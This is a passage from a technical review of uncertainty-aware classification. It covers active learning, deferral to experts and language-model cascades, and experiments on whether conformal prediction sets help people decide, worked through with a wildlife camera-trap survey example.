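The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help the model place the boundary. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous pictures, which may be why the two rankings hardly differed there. The researchers also note that the estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be at fault, rather than the principle. Young's experiment supports this, since the disagreement between those networks almost vanished while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed high.

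The 2019 experiments used small datasets, added one label at a time, and used models for which epistemic uncertainty is easier to calculate. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The formula for epistemic uncertainty also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared several versions on images and found that the one based on zero-one loss improved active learning the most. For each network, this version takes the probability the network gives its own top class and subtracts the probability it gives the ensemble's top class. Averaged over the networks, the difference is 0.12 for the rare coat, 0.03 for dusk and 0 for the other two photographs. It is above zero only if the networks disagree about the top class, so it is closely related to having several undominated classes. The paper compared only versions of epistemic uncertainty, so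 its result does not contradict the benchmark's finding about margin sampling.

Margin sampling is therefore the better starting point for a wildlife survey, even one that uses a credal classifier. The survey team can check this on its own data by hiding the existing labels on its photographs, running the loop once with each ranking, and counting the errors and indeterminate predictions on a separate test set.

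### Reusing the answers to deferred cases

Deferral also produces labels. When a biologist identifies a photograph, the survey team can store the answer with it and add both to the next round of training. A larger model's answers can serve the same purpose.

Language models can reuse stored answers without retraining. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Deferral to Learning*, built a cascade in which the large model, after solving a question, also writes a general strategy for similar ones. The system stores the question, answer and strategy. For each new question, it finds the two most similar stored questions and adds their entries to the small model's input. The small model was GPT-3.5-turbo and the large one was Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are the results with and without the store, on three sets of mathematics questions and one on the history of NASA:

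| | Questions sent to the large model | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 59% → 31% | 66.0% → 70.4% | 15.0% → 48.1% |
| GSM-Plus | 46% → 32% | 52.8% → 58.3% | 22.5% → 38.7% |
| MetaMath | 49% → 24% | 65.2% → 71.6% | 35.0% → 58.2% |
| NASA history | 27% → 23% | 71.9% → 72.6% | 66.2% → 66.7% |

The mathematics sets contain many variants of the same problems, which makes earlier strategies unusually useful. Gains were small on the NASA questions, which don't have many such variants. Both models are also old, and a stronger small model would have less to learn from the large one. The longer inputs more than doubled the number of tokens the small model processed, but total fees still fell by 16% to 52%.

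When the researchers stored only questions and answers, without the strategies, the small model's accuracy on the NASA questions dropped to 28%, and the cascade sent 65% of them to the large model. For a survey that uses a language model to read photographs, this suggests storing the biologist's reasons, such as the shape of the ears or the way the tail hangs, as well as the label "coyote". Wu and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the small model on the stored material from time to time.

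### Missing labels for the cases the model keeps

If a survey trains its model only on deferred photographs, the training data will include none of the mistakes the model makes with confidence. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the small model made 40 errors on the 750 it kept, and nobody would have labelled any of those 750.

The mix of species in the new labels also differs from the mix in all the photographs. Suppose 100 of the 250 deferred photographs and 50 of the 750 others show coyotes. Coyotes make up 15% of all the photographs but 40% of the new labels, so a model trained on those labels would report coyotes too often.

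The remedy is to label a random sample of the photographs that the model kept. On average, a sample of 75 would contain four of the 40 errors and five coyotes. Since the survey labels one in ten of these photographs, each labelled one should count ten times in training. The weighted share of coyotes is then (100 + 5 × 10) / (250 + 75 × 10), or 15%. But the sample can easily miss a rare problem. If the model confidently mislabels only five of the 750 photographs, there is a 59% chance that the sample includes none of the five. The survey should therefore draw a new sample in every round.

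Active learning creates a similar gap. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a classifier that keeps selecting examples near its current boundary for labelling and misses a whole group in an unexplored region. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen photographs also guards against this.

### Expert errors in the training data

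If the biologist mislabels 15% of the 250 deferred photographs, about 38 of the new labels will be wrong. With the larger model's answers, 60 would be wrong. A credal set does not protect against these errors, because existing credal methods for deep learning all assume that the training labels are precise, as *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) points out.

Consistent errors do the most damage. If the volunteer who calls every coyote a dog supplies the labels, the retrained model will learn to call coyotes dogs too. It will also become more confident and defer fewer coyotes, which looks like progress. Storing the volunteer's answers as the truth would make the volunteer appear right every time, so these records can't be used to train a deferral rule.

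To detect such errors, a second expert can label some of the photographs without seeing the first expert's answers. Two experts may make the same mistake, so the survey also needs some animals identified from DNA or other physical evidence and reserved for testing.

Experts can also record their doubts instead of guessing. Hoarau, Lemaire and colleagues use labels such as "wolf or coyote, probably wolf" and rank examples by a weighted sum of how much the evidence conflicts and how imprecise it is. They tested this on 15 datasets, including one where people had recorded their uncertainty about two breeds of dog. On the dog data, their method needed 18% of the labels to reach 99% of the accuracy achieved with all of them, while ordinary uncertainty sampling needed 38%.

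Their method had the highest average accuracy on ten datasets, but its lead was statistically significant on only four. The researchers also chose the weights that did best on the same datasets, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The experiment compared ways of choosing examples, so it does not show how much the hesitant labels themselves helped.

Another option is a classifier that tolerates some wrong labels. *Evidential Nearest Neighbours in Active Learning* (Zhu, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes one that gives closer neighbours more weight. In the paper's example, two wrong labels give the wrong class a majority among five neighbours, but the classifier assigns 0.81 of its belief to the right class because the correctly labelled neighbours are closer. In tests with some deliberately corrupted labels, the gains over an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier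 were modest and did not appear on every dataset.

### Ambiguous cases that use up the budget

A photograph that fits two species equally well can stay near the top of the ranking however many similar ones the expert labels. Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier show how repeatedly labelling such cases can even make a classifier worse. In their example, a naive Bayes classifier uses two yes-or-no features, and the pool contains unlimited copies of each combination. Uncertainty sampling eventually requests labels only for the most ambiguous combination, where the true split between the classes is 40 to 60. The classifier's estimate of the overall class proportions moves to that split, although the true proportions are 30 to 70. For another combination, its estimate for the more probable class falls from 0.63 to 0.45, so it predicts the wrong class.

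In an ordinary pool, each photograph can be labelled only once, so no single photograph can use much of the labelling budget. But wildlife cameras often take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and a burst of blurred silhouettes could use much of a season's budget. The survey team can label one picture per burst and cap the number of labels for each group of similar photographs.

It can also compare the model's predictions for such a group before and after retraining. If the probability intervals are already narrow but wolf and coyote still have similar probabilities, and a second expert often disagrees with the first, the remaining budget is better spent on other photographs or on a new measurement. This check is especially important with margin sampling, which selects the silhouette for labelling first.

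## Testing whether people decide better with a set than with one label

A system can also show an indeterminate prediction directly to the person who has to decide. A volunteer labelling the photograph taken at dusk would see "wolf or coyote" beside it instead of "wolf". The list is more likely than a single label to include the right species, but the volunteer still has to choose.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that, in four cancer classification tasks, the conformal set contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the classifier's top label was wrong. No doctors took part, so the study did not test whether they would choose the right label from the set.

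*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users of a set. An expert verifier picks the true label whenever the set contains it, so the verifier's accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks any label in the set with equal probability. Suppose a classifier's top label is right 75% of the time and its sets always contain two labels, with 95% coverage. The verifier would be right 95% of the time and the guesser 47.5%, so sets could help or hurt compared with copying the top label, depending on how people use them.

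### One diagnosis or four

Most machines that record electrocardiograms (ECGs), which show the heart's electrical activity, also propose a diagnosis. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested whether doctors do better with one proposal or four. Thirty junior doctors, half of them in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between readings. In one reading, they had no proposals and wrote their own diagnoses. In another, they had one proposal per ECG, deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, which they could confirm or replace. In the last, they had to choose from four proposals, one of which was right.

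When the single proposal was right, the cardiology group accepted it 90% of the time and the others 88%. When it was wrong, they still accepted it 31% and 42% of the time. (The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.)

The researchers also calculated odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The baseline appears to be a single wrong proposal. Compared with that baseline, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposal, 4.43 times as high with four proposals and 10.87 times as high with a single correct proposal.

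One proposal is therefore better than four if it is right often enough. Suppose doctors read 40% of ECGs correctly when the single proposal is wrong. The odds ratios then imply that they would read about 88% correctly when it is right and 75% when they see four proposals. A single proposal would match the four if it were right about 73% of the time, but in the experiment it was right only half the time.

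Other parts of the design also favoured the four proposals. The proposals always included the right diagnosis, and choosing from a list is easier than writing a diagnosis from scratch. The doctors also received the proposals in the last phase, after they had already seen every ECG twice, though they had received no feedback.

Novotny and colleagues suggest that seeing several proposals reduces anchoring, the tendency to stick to a suggestion after seeing it, and makes doctors judge more carefully. They report that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with four proposals, but the correlation between the two rose only from 0.21 without proposals to 0.23 with four in the cardiology group, and it fell from 0.21 to 0.18 in the other group.

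### More trust but the same accuracy

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, compared conformal sets with single labels. They showed 18 small photographs from a dataset with 100 classes to two groups of 15 people. One group saw the classifier's top label, and the other saw a conformal set with a coverage target of 90%.

People with sets and people with one label were both right 76% of the time. On the hardest third of the photographs, people with sets scored 66% and people with one label 64%. On the easiest third, the scores were 87% and 90%. However, people with sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the other group, and found the predictions more useful.

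The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The researchers also chose the photographs by hand, including two at each of three levels of difficulty where the top label was wrong but the set contained the correct one. This gave people with sets a chance to correct the classifier's mistakes, yet they were no more accurate overall.

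In a second experiment, Babbar and colleagues compared ordinary conformal sets with a system that deferred some photographs to the person without showing a set, and showed smaller sets for the others. Sixty people in two groups each labelled 15 photographs. For 12 of these, both kinds of set contained the correct label, but the deferring system's set was smaller. People labelled 88% of these 12 correctly with the smaller sets and 81% with the ordinary ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

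For the other three photographs, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels and the new system showed no set. People shown the ordinary sets chose one of those wrong labels 93% of the time. Over all 15 photographs, accuracy was 76% with the new system and 67% with ordinary sets. The researchers had picked photographs on which the new system should do well, so the gain on a random sample would probably be smaller.

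### Comparing four displays

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a much larger experiment, with 599 valid participants. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 classes, and earned a bonus for every correct label. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays:

- no prediction
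- the classifier's top label with its probability
- the top ten labels with their probabilities
- a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%, sorted by probability but without the numbers

Everyone could search the full list of classes and give an answer that was not in the display.

People's accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with one label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with conformal sets. The classifier's top label was right for about 58% of the photographs they saw, so people with any of the three aids did better than the classifier.

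These averages depend heavily on the choice of photographs. The researchers had corrupted three quarters of them with severe blur, snow or frost, and half were hard for the classifier. They also divided the photographs by whether the conformal set was relatively small or large. The table gives people's accuracy, with the share of photographs for which the display contained the true label in brackets:

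| | Average set size | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

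On the easy corrupted photographs, the single label was always right, so the other labels in a set could only distract people. On the hard ones with smaller sets, the single label was always wrong, while the set usually included the right label, which explains the 28-point advantage of sets there. People who saw no prediction scored 23.6% on these hard photographs, so the wrong label seems to have been worse than no label.

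On the hard corrupted photographs with larger sets, people scored 52.2% with no prediction, about the same as with sets. They did better with sets than with one label or ten mainly because showing them one label or ten lowered their accuracy.

On the corrupted photographs, people did about 10 points worse with sets than with one label when the photograph was easy, and about 19 points better when it was hard. Sets would therefore be better overall if more than about a third of the photographs were hard.

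The conformal guarantee did not apply to the corrupted photographs, because the calibration photographs were uncorrupted. The sets still contained the correct label for 90% of the hard photographs because they grew to include many more labels. Zhang and colleagues found coverage closer to 80% in other samples of corrupted photographs, so the advantage of sets might be smaller there.

People with sets also searched less for other answers. For the corrupted photographs, 48% of people with sets always chose an answer from the set, while 3% of people with one label always accepted it. About 60% of people with one label used the class hierarchy to look for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of those with ten labels or a set.

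People valued sets and single labels about equally, whereas those in Babbar and colleagues' experiment valued sets more. When asked what they would pay to use the same display again, they offered an average of $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for one label.

### Conformal sets and fixed sets of three

A conformal set differs from a single label both in offering alternatives and in varying its length with the classifier's uncertainty. To separate the two, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, compared conformal sets with the classifier's top three labels. A third group had no help. There were three tasks, with 50 people per group in each:

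- naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds
- identifying the emotion in an online comment
- deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as a company or a politician

The researchers set the coverage target for the conformal sets to match how often the top three labels included the correct one, and told participants this figure. Neither display gave probabilities or ranked the labels. Participants saw the correct answer after each choice.

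The effect sizes in the table are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person in the better group outscores about 69% of the other group.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the top label | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
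| Top three labels contain the truth | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contains the truth | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of three labels over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect of conformal sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal sets over three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

All these effects were statistically significant except the effect of three labels compared with no help on the object task. Conformal sets clearly saved people time only on the name task.

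The experiment had no group that always saw a single label, so it can't show whether people decide better with a set than with one label. Many of the conformal sets contained only one label, and conformal sets helped people most in those cases. Part of their advantage over sets of three labels may therefore come from showing a single label when the classifier is confident.

A follow-up on the emotion task supports this explanation. It used the same classifier but built the sets less efficiently, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, compared with 55.4% for three labels. For sets of a given size, people did about equally well with either method, but the less efficient one produced fewer single-label sets.

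On the emotion and name tasks, the classifier's top label alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays. For emotions, it was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with conformal sets. On the object task, all the groups of people were more accurate than the classifier, but people with sets did worse than people without help on several kinds of object that the classifier recognised poorly, such as batteries and buckets.

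### Unequal benefits

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) later tested who benefits from sets. They recruited 600 people for three new tasks: identifying someone's occupation from a photograph, doing so from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice recording. Each group again had 50 people, and there was no single-label group.

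One group saw ordinary conformal sets, with a 90% coverage target over all cases. For another, the researchers set the coverage target separately for each demographic category, so that, for instance, sets for photographs of older and younger people contained the truth equally often. Researchers generally regard equal coverage as a way to make conformal sets fair. The table compares the odds of a correct answer with the odds for people who had no help, so a value above 1 means that the sets helped:

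| | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs of middle-aged people | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs of older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies of women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies of men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices of women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Voices of men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalising coverage across categories made the benefits of the sets less equal in all three tasks. Categories that are harder to classify need longer sets to reach the same coverage, and longer sets helped people less. In the photograph task, equalising coverage raised the largest difference in average set size between age categories from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Differences in benefit closely followed differences in set size and in the share of single-label sets, but not differences in coverage.

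Some individual results are uncertain, including the apparent harm for photographs of older people, but the pattern was the same in each task. A wildlife survey could have the same problem with photographs taken at night. Raising their coverage to match that of daytime photographs would lengthen the lists, which might make the lists less useful to volunteers.

### Tests with doctors

Most of these participants were members of the public doing tasks that need no special training. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 cardiologists. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each ECG, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system.

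Cardiologists given sets were significantly more accurate. The effect size was 0.53 for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation relevant to the case also improved accuracy, with an effect size of 0.62.

This study is more direct evidence for sets than the earlier ECG study, because it compares how specialists do with sets and with single suggestions. But the advice was simulated, so the researchers chose how often the single diagnosis was wrong and how often the set contained the correct one. A real system might have a different balance of errors, which could make the advantage of sets larger or smaller.

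Experience also seems to matter when people see a single suggestion. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine*, which did not test sets, asked primary care doctors and members of the public to diagnose skin conditions from images. A wrong AI diagnosis reduced the public's accuracy by 14.6%, or by 21.1% if it came with an explanation written by a language model. Doctors were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement, and, unlike in the cardiology study, the explanations did not significantly change their accuracy.

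Much of the medical research on conformal sets does not test how people make decisions with them. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares conformal sets with several experts' labels for the same cell images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. A doctor would have to rule those out, which could reduce the benefit of high coverage.

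### Why the results differ

Three quantities determine how accurate people are with any display. Let c be the share of cases where the display contains the true label, a the chance that a person chooses that label when it is there, and b the chance that they find it when it is not. Then

accuracy = c · a + (1 − c) · b.

Replacing a single label with a set raises the chance that the true label is shown (c), but it can lower people's accuracy both when the true label is shown (a) and when it isn't (b). On the easy corrupted photographs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, both displays always included the true label, and people's accuracy was 89.6% with one label and 79.5% with sets. On the hard ones with smaller sets, the single label was always wrong, and accuracy was 16.9%. The sets included the true label 90% of the time. People probably chose it only about half the time when it was in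 the set, but that still raised their accuracy to 45.1%.

Suppose a model's top label is right for 70% of the photographs in a species survey. Volunteers who see that label accept it 95% of the time when it is right and find the true species 20% of the time when it is wrong, so they label 72.5% of photographs correctly. If they see a set of labels instead, it contains the true species 90% of the time, and when it doesn't, they find the true species only 5% of the time. To match their accuracy with the single label, they would have to choose correctly from 80% of the sets that contain the true species.

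The more often the classifier's top label is right, the less a set can add. Novotny and colleagues made half of the single proposals wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. To help, the set must also contain the true label when the top label is wrong. When Babbar and colleagues' sets missed the true label, people nearly always chose a wrong label from the set.

Longer sets contain the true label more often but make it harder to find. People in Zhang and colleagues' experiment scored 74.2% on hard uncorrupted photographs with sets averaging 8 labels and 52.8% with sets averaging 51.5, although both kinds of set contained the true label 90% of the time. Some of this gap may arise because photographs with longer sets are also harder for people. In Cresswell and colleagues' first experiment, unaided people also did worse on the cases with longer sets. The follow-up on the emotion task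 is better evidence because it changed the sets while keeping the classifier and the task the same.

**Number of possible classes.** Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had to choose one of 1,000 labels. Even if they recognised an object, they might not have thought of its name without a list to remind them. This may explain why all three aids raised accuracy by more than 20 points. People choosing among a few familiar classes don't need such reminders.

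Experts may be better at picking the correct label from a set, as the verifier model assumes, but they may also be right more often without a set. In the cardiology study, less experienced doctors gained more from sets. None of these experiments compared short and long sets for experts and beginners, so they don't show whether experts can handle longer sets.

Zhang and colleagues showed probabilities with the one-label and ten-label displays but not with sets. They suggest that the probabilities helped people with ten labels do better than people with sets on easy corrupted photographs, where both displays always included the correct label. Cresswell and colleagues gave no probabilities with either kind of set, so their comparison avoids this problem. A fairer test of sets against single labels would show probabilities in both displays or in neither.

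A set without probabilities has no single best use. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies people might follow, which can lead to different answers from the same set. Suppose a volunteer looks at a photograph and assigns probabilities of 0.20 to wolf, 0.30 to coyote and 0.50 to dog. The volunteer then sees the set "wolf or coyote", with a stated coverage of 90%.

A volunteer could divide the 90% between wolf and coyote in proportion to their own probabilities for the two, and leave 10% for dog. This gives 0.36 for wolf, 0.54 for coyote and 0.10 for dog, so the answer changes from dog to coyote. The calculation assumes that the average coverage applies to this photograph, which it may not. A volunteer who treats the labels in the set as equally likely would toss a coin between wolf and coyote. One who wants to avoid the worst outcome would answer "wolf" if missing a wolf were the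 more serious mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' participants also used sets in different ways. About 39% of those with sets said they looked at the predictions first and then judged whether the predictions were right, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it against the set. Experiments with equally good sets could therefore have different results if their participants approached the task differently.

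### What carries over to undominated sets

None of these experiments used sets of undominated classes. A person who sees "wolf or coyote" has the same choice to make whichever method produced the list, so some of the findings probably carry over. Shorter lists are likely to be easier to use, and people are likely to accept a wrong label if it is the only one shown and to be misled by a list that omits the correct one.

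People may not trust undominated sets to the same degree as conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the conformal sets contained the correct answer, and participants chose an answer from the set at almost exactly that rate. On the object task, for example, the stated coverage was 94% and participants chose from the set 95% of the time. An undominated set has no guaranteed coverage to state, but a survey team could measure how often its undominated sets contain the correct answer on held-out photographs and tell volunteers the result, preferably with separate figures for sets with one label and sets with several.

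Separate figures matter because a single label can mean different things. In the conformal experiments, it usually meant that the classifier was confident, and people did best in those cases. But a single undominated class can come with much less confidence. If all three networks give wolf 0.50 and coyote 0.45, for example, the volunteer sees only "wolf". The experiments with wrong single labels suggest that many volunteers would accept that label even when it is wrong. Showing the probability range for wolf, or adding coyote because its probability is so close, might prevent some of these mistakes, but these experiments tested neither change.

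The benefit of a list also depends on what it rules out. For the photograph at dusk, "wolf or coyote" excludes only dog. If volunteers would label 5% of such photographs "dog", always wrongly, the list can correct at most that 5% by excluding dog. It could also help in other ways, such as prompting volunteers to look more closely. A biologist who already knows that the animal isn't a dog learns little from the list. In a survey with 200 species, a list of two would rule out far more.

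Researchers could test undominated sets directly by randomly assigning people to see the averaged network's top label, a conformal set, an undominated set or no prediction for the same photographs. If the two kinds of set had the same average size, any difference in accuracy between the people shown each kind would reflect which classes the sets contained and which photographs got more than one class.

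## Choosing the set and how far the expert may depart from it

The designer of a display that shows volunteers lists such as "wolf or coyote" has to decide how long the lists should be and whether volunteers must choose from them. A short list is easier to choose from but omits the true species more often.

The best list length depends on the person. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* also considers people who sometimes act as the expert verifier and otherwise as the random guesser. Suppose that lists of two species contain the true one 85% of the time and lists of five contain it 97% of the time. The verifier would be right 85% of the time with two species and 97% with five, while the guesser would be right 42.5% of the time with two and 19.4% with five. A person who mixes the two roles does better with five species only if they act as the verifier in more than about two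 thirds of cases.

### Searching for the best error rate

Coverage targets of 90% and 95% are conventions and may not be best for the person using the set. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead search for the conformal error rate (1 minus the coverage target) at which the expert is right most often. Their system requires the expert to choose from the set, so the expert does not have to judge when to trust the system but is always wrong when the set omits the true label.

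The search has four steps:

1. Record the expert's unaided answers to labelled cases, and calculate how often the expert gives each answer for each true class.
2. List the thresholds to compare. With m calibration cases, there are only m different ones.
3. Predict the expert's accuracy for each threshold. If the set omits the true class, the prediction is 0. Otherwise, it is the expert's usual rate of giving the right answer, divided by the expert's total rate of giving any answer in the set.
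4. Subtract a margin for sampling error and choose the threshold with the highest result.

Step 3 can be applied to the two biologists who each labelled 20 wolves, 20 coyotes and 20 dogs. The table gives their predicted accuracy on the photograph taken at dusk, using the averaged probabilities:

| True species | First biologist, no list | First biologist, must choose wolf or coyote | Second biologist, no list | Second biologist, must choose wolf or coyote |
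|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (0.52) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Coyote (0.40) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Dog (0.08) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The set helps the second biologist, who sometimes mistakes wolves and coyotes for dogs, but harms the first, who rarely makes that mistake and always recognises a dog.

In simulations based on real people's answers, experts using the system had an error rate about 80% lower than when working alone and more than 72% lower than the classifier's. But the simulated experts chose from the sets exactly as step 3 assumes, and real people may not.

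### Learning from one answer about many settings

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) replaces the model of the expert with experts' real answers. Testing every threshold separately would require too many answers, so the paper adds an assumption called counterfactual monotonicity. Under this assumption, an expert who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, and an expert who fails would also have failed with any larger set.

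Suppose that five thresholds produce these sets for a photograph of a coyote:

- wolf
- wolf, coyote
- wolf, coyote, dog
- wolf, coyote, dog, fox
- wolf, coyote, dog, fox, jackal

A volunteer sees the set of three. If they correctly answer "coyote", they would also have been right with "wolf, coyote". We know without any assumption that they would have been wrong with "wolf" alone. If they wrongly answer "dog", they would also have been wrong with the two longer sets and with "wolf". One answer can therefore be used to score three or four of the five thresholds.

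The procedure tests the middle threshold among those it has not yet scored, so each answer lets it score at least about half of them. With 120 thresholds, about seven answers are enough to score each one once. The procedure repeats this with new photographs and drops a threshold when its accuracy is clearly below another's. It can only do so if someone eventually supplies the true labels.

Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person cannot judge the same photograph afresh with two different sets. Researchers can test a weaker version, interventional monotonicity, which requires only that people do at least as well on average with the smaller set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found support for it on images that were not too easy. They also shuffled the right and wrong answers among the sets containing the true label, which violates interventional monotonicity. Even when they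 did this for every image, one version of the procedure found a threshold that gave accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

The assumption could still fail when a longer list makes people look more carefully. For example, a volunteer might recognise a coyote only because seeing "jackal" on the list prompted them to check the ears.

### Requiring a choice or allowing "Other"

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy images. The images came from 16 everyday classes, such as chair, bear and truck. The researchers tested every set that the conformal method could produce for each image, using one classifier and 120 calibration images. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any label outside the set.

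People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one across the whole competitive range of error rates. The thresholds found from real answers also did better than the one chosen with the earlier model of the expert.

The researchers explain the strict version's advantage by noting that, under the lenient version, people found the true label outside the set less often than they answered wrongly when the set contained it. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of forcing a choice from the set, because some of those wrong answers were labels in the set, which people could also have chosen under the strict version. Forcing a choice helps only when someone would otherwise leave a set that contains the true label, and would pick that label if restricted to the set.

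The balance could easily change with the person or the data. These figures are invented to show how:

| | Volunteer | Biologist | Volunteer, new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the true species | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Person leaves the set when it contains the true species | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Person would then choose correctly if forced | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Person finds the true species when the set omits it | 20% | 70% | 20% |
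| Accuracy gained by forcing a choice | 4.5 points | 0.9 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy lost by forcing a choice | 2 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Forcing a choice from the set helps the volunteer at the original site. It harms the biologist, who often knows when the set omits the true species, and the volunteer at the new site, where this happens much more often. The study could not reveal either problem because its participants were less accurate than the classifier and its calibration and test images came from the same collection. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with specialists but note that these are expensive. Their own study cost £7,150 without any specialists.

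An expert who must choose from the set can never be more accurate, on average, than the set's coverage. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues compare their system to aircraft controls that limit what a pilot can do in normal operation, and accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. In a wildlife survey, the off switch could be a button that rejects the whole set. If experts begin to use it much more often, the sets may no longer suit the photographs.

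The same research group has since applied the idea to decisions made in sequence. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a wildfire-containment game in which an AI agent narrowed the actions they could take. This improved their decisions, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to labelling images.

### Harm to people who would have been right alone

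Even if forcing experts to choose from a prediction set raises their average accuracy, they will get wrong some cases they would otherwise have got right. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as the share of such cases.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, a set harms a person exactly when the person would have given the right answer unaided and the set omits it. The probability of harm can therefore be estimated from a survey of unaided answers before anyone uses the system. For the photograph at dusk, "wolf or coyote" harms the first biologist with a probability of 0.08, the chance that the animal is a dog. The second biologist recognises only half of dogs, so the probability is 0.04. The set would correct the second biologist with a probability of about 0.06, so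 it helps that biologist on balance.

If only the weaker, average version of the assumption holds, a set might also harm someone when it contains the true label. The researchers can then give only a range, from the estimate above to that estimate plus the chance that the person would be wrong without the set and the set contains the true label. The upper end is 0.33 for the first biologist and 0.15 for the second. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often this wide in practice.

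To control harm, they use an extension of conformal prediction called conformal risk control. It needs calibration cases with the true label and a person's unaided answer. For each threshold, the method counts the cases in which the person was right but the set omits the true label. It then allows only thresholds for which

(harmed cases + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

With 500 calibration cases and a harm limit of 1%, a threshold qualifies if it harms at most four of those cases. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the average harm on new cases then stays within the limit. Longer sets can only reduce this harm, so the designer can choose the most accurate threshold that qualifies. Under the weaker assumption, the sets must be neither too short nor too long, because longer sets raise the upper end of the range of possible harm.

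In tests on the noisy images, every restriction caused some harm, and the sets with the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. The designer therefore has to choose between fewer total errors and fewer errors caused by the system. In a survey where only the totals matter, the harm is acceptable if the gains are larger. A hospital may give more weight to a patient whose doctor would have made the right diagnosis without the system, though a patient whose doctor would have been wrong without it has an equally strong interest in its use.

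The limit applies to the average and counts all errors as equally bad. A system could stay below 1% overall while doing most of its harm to one group of patients or one rare species.

### Coverage and the decision

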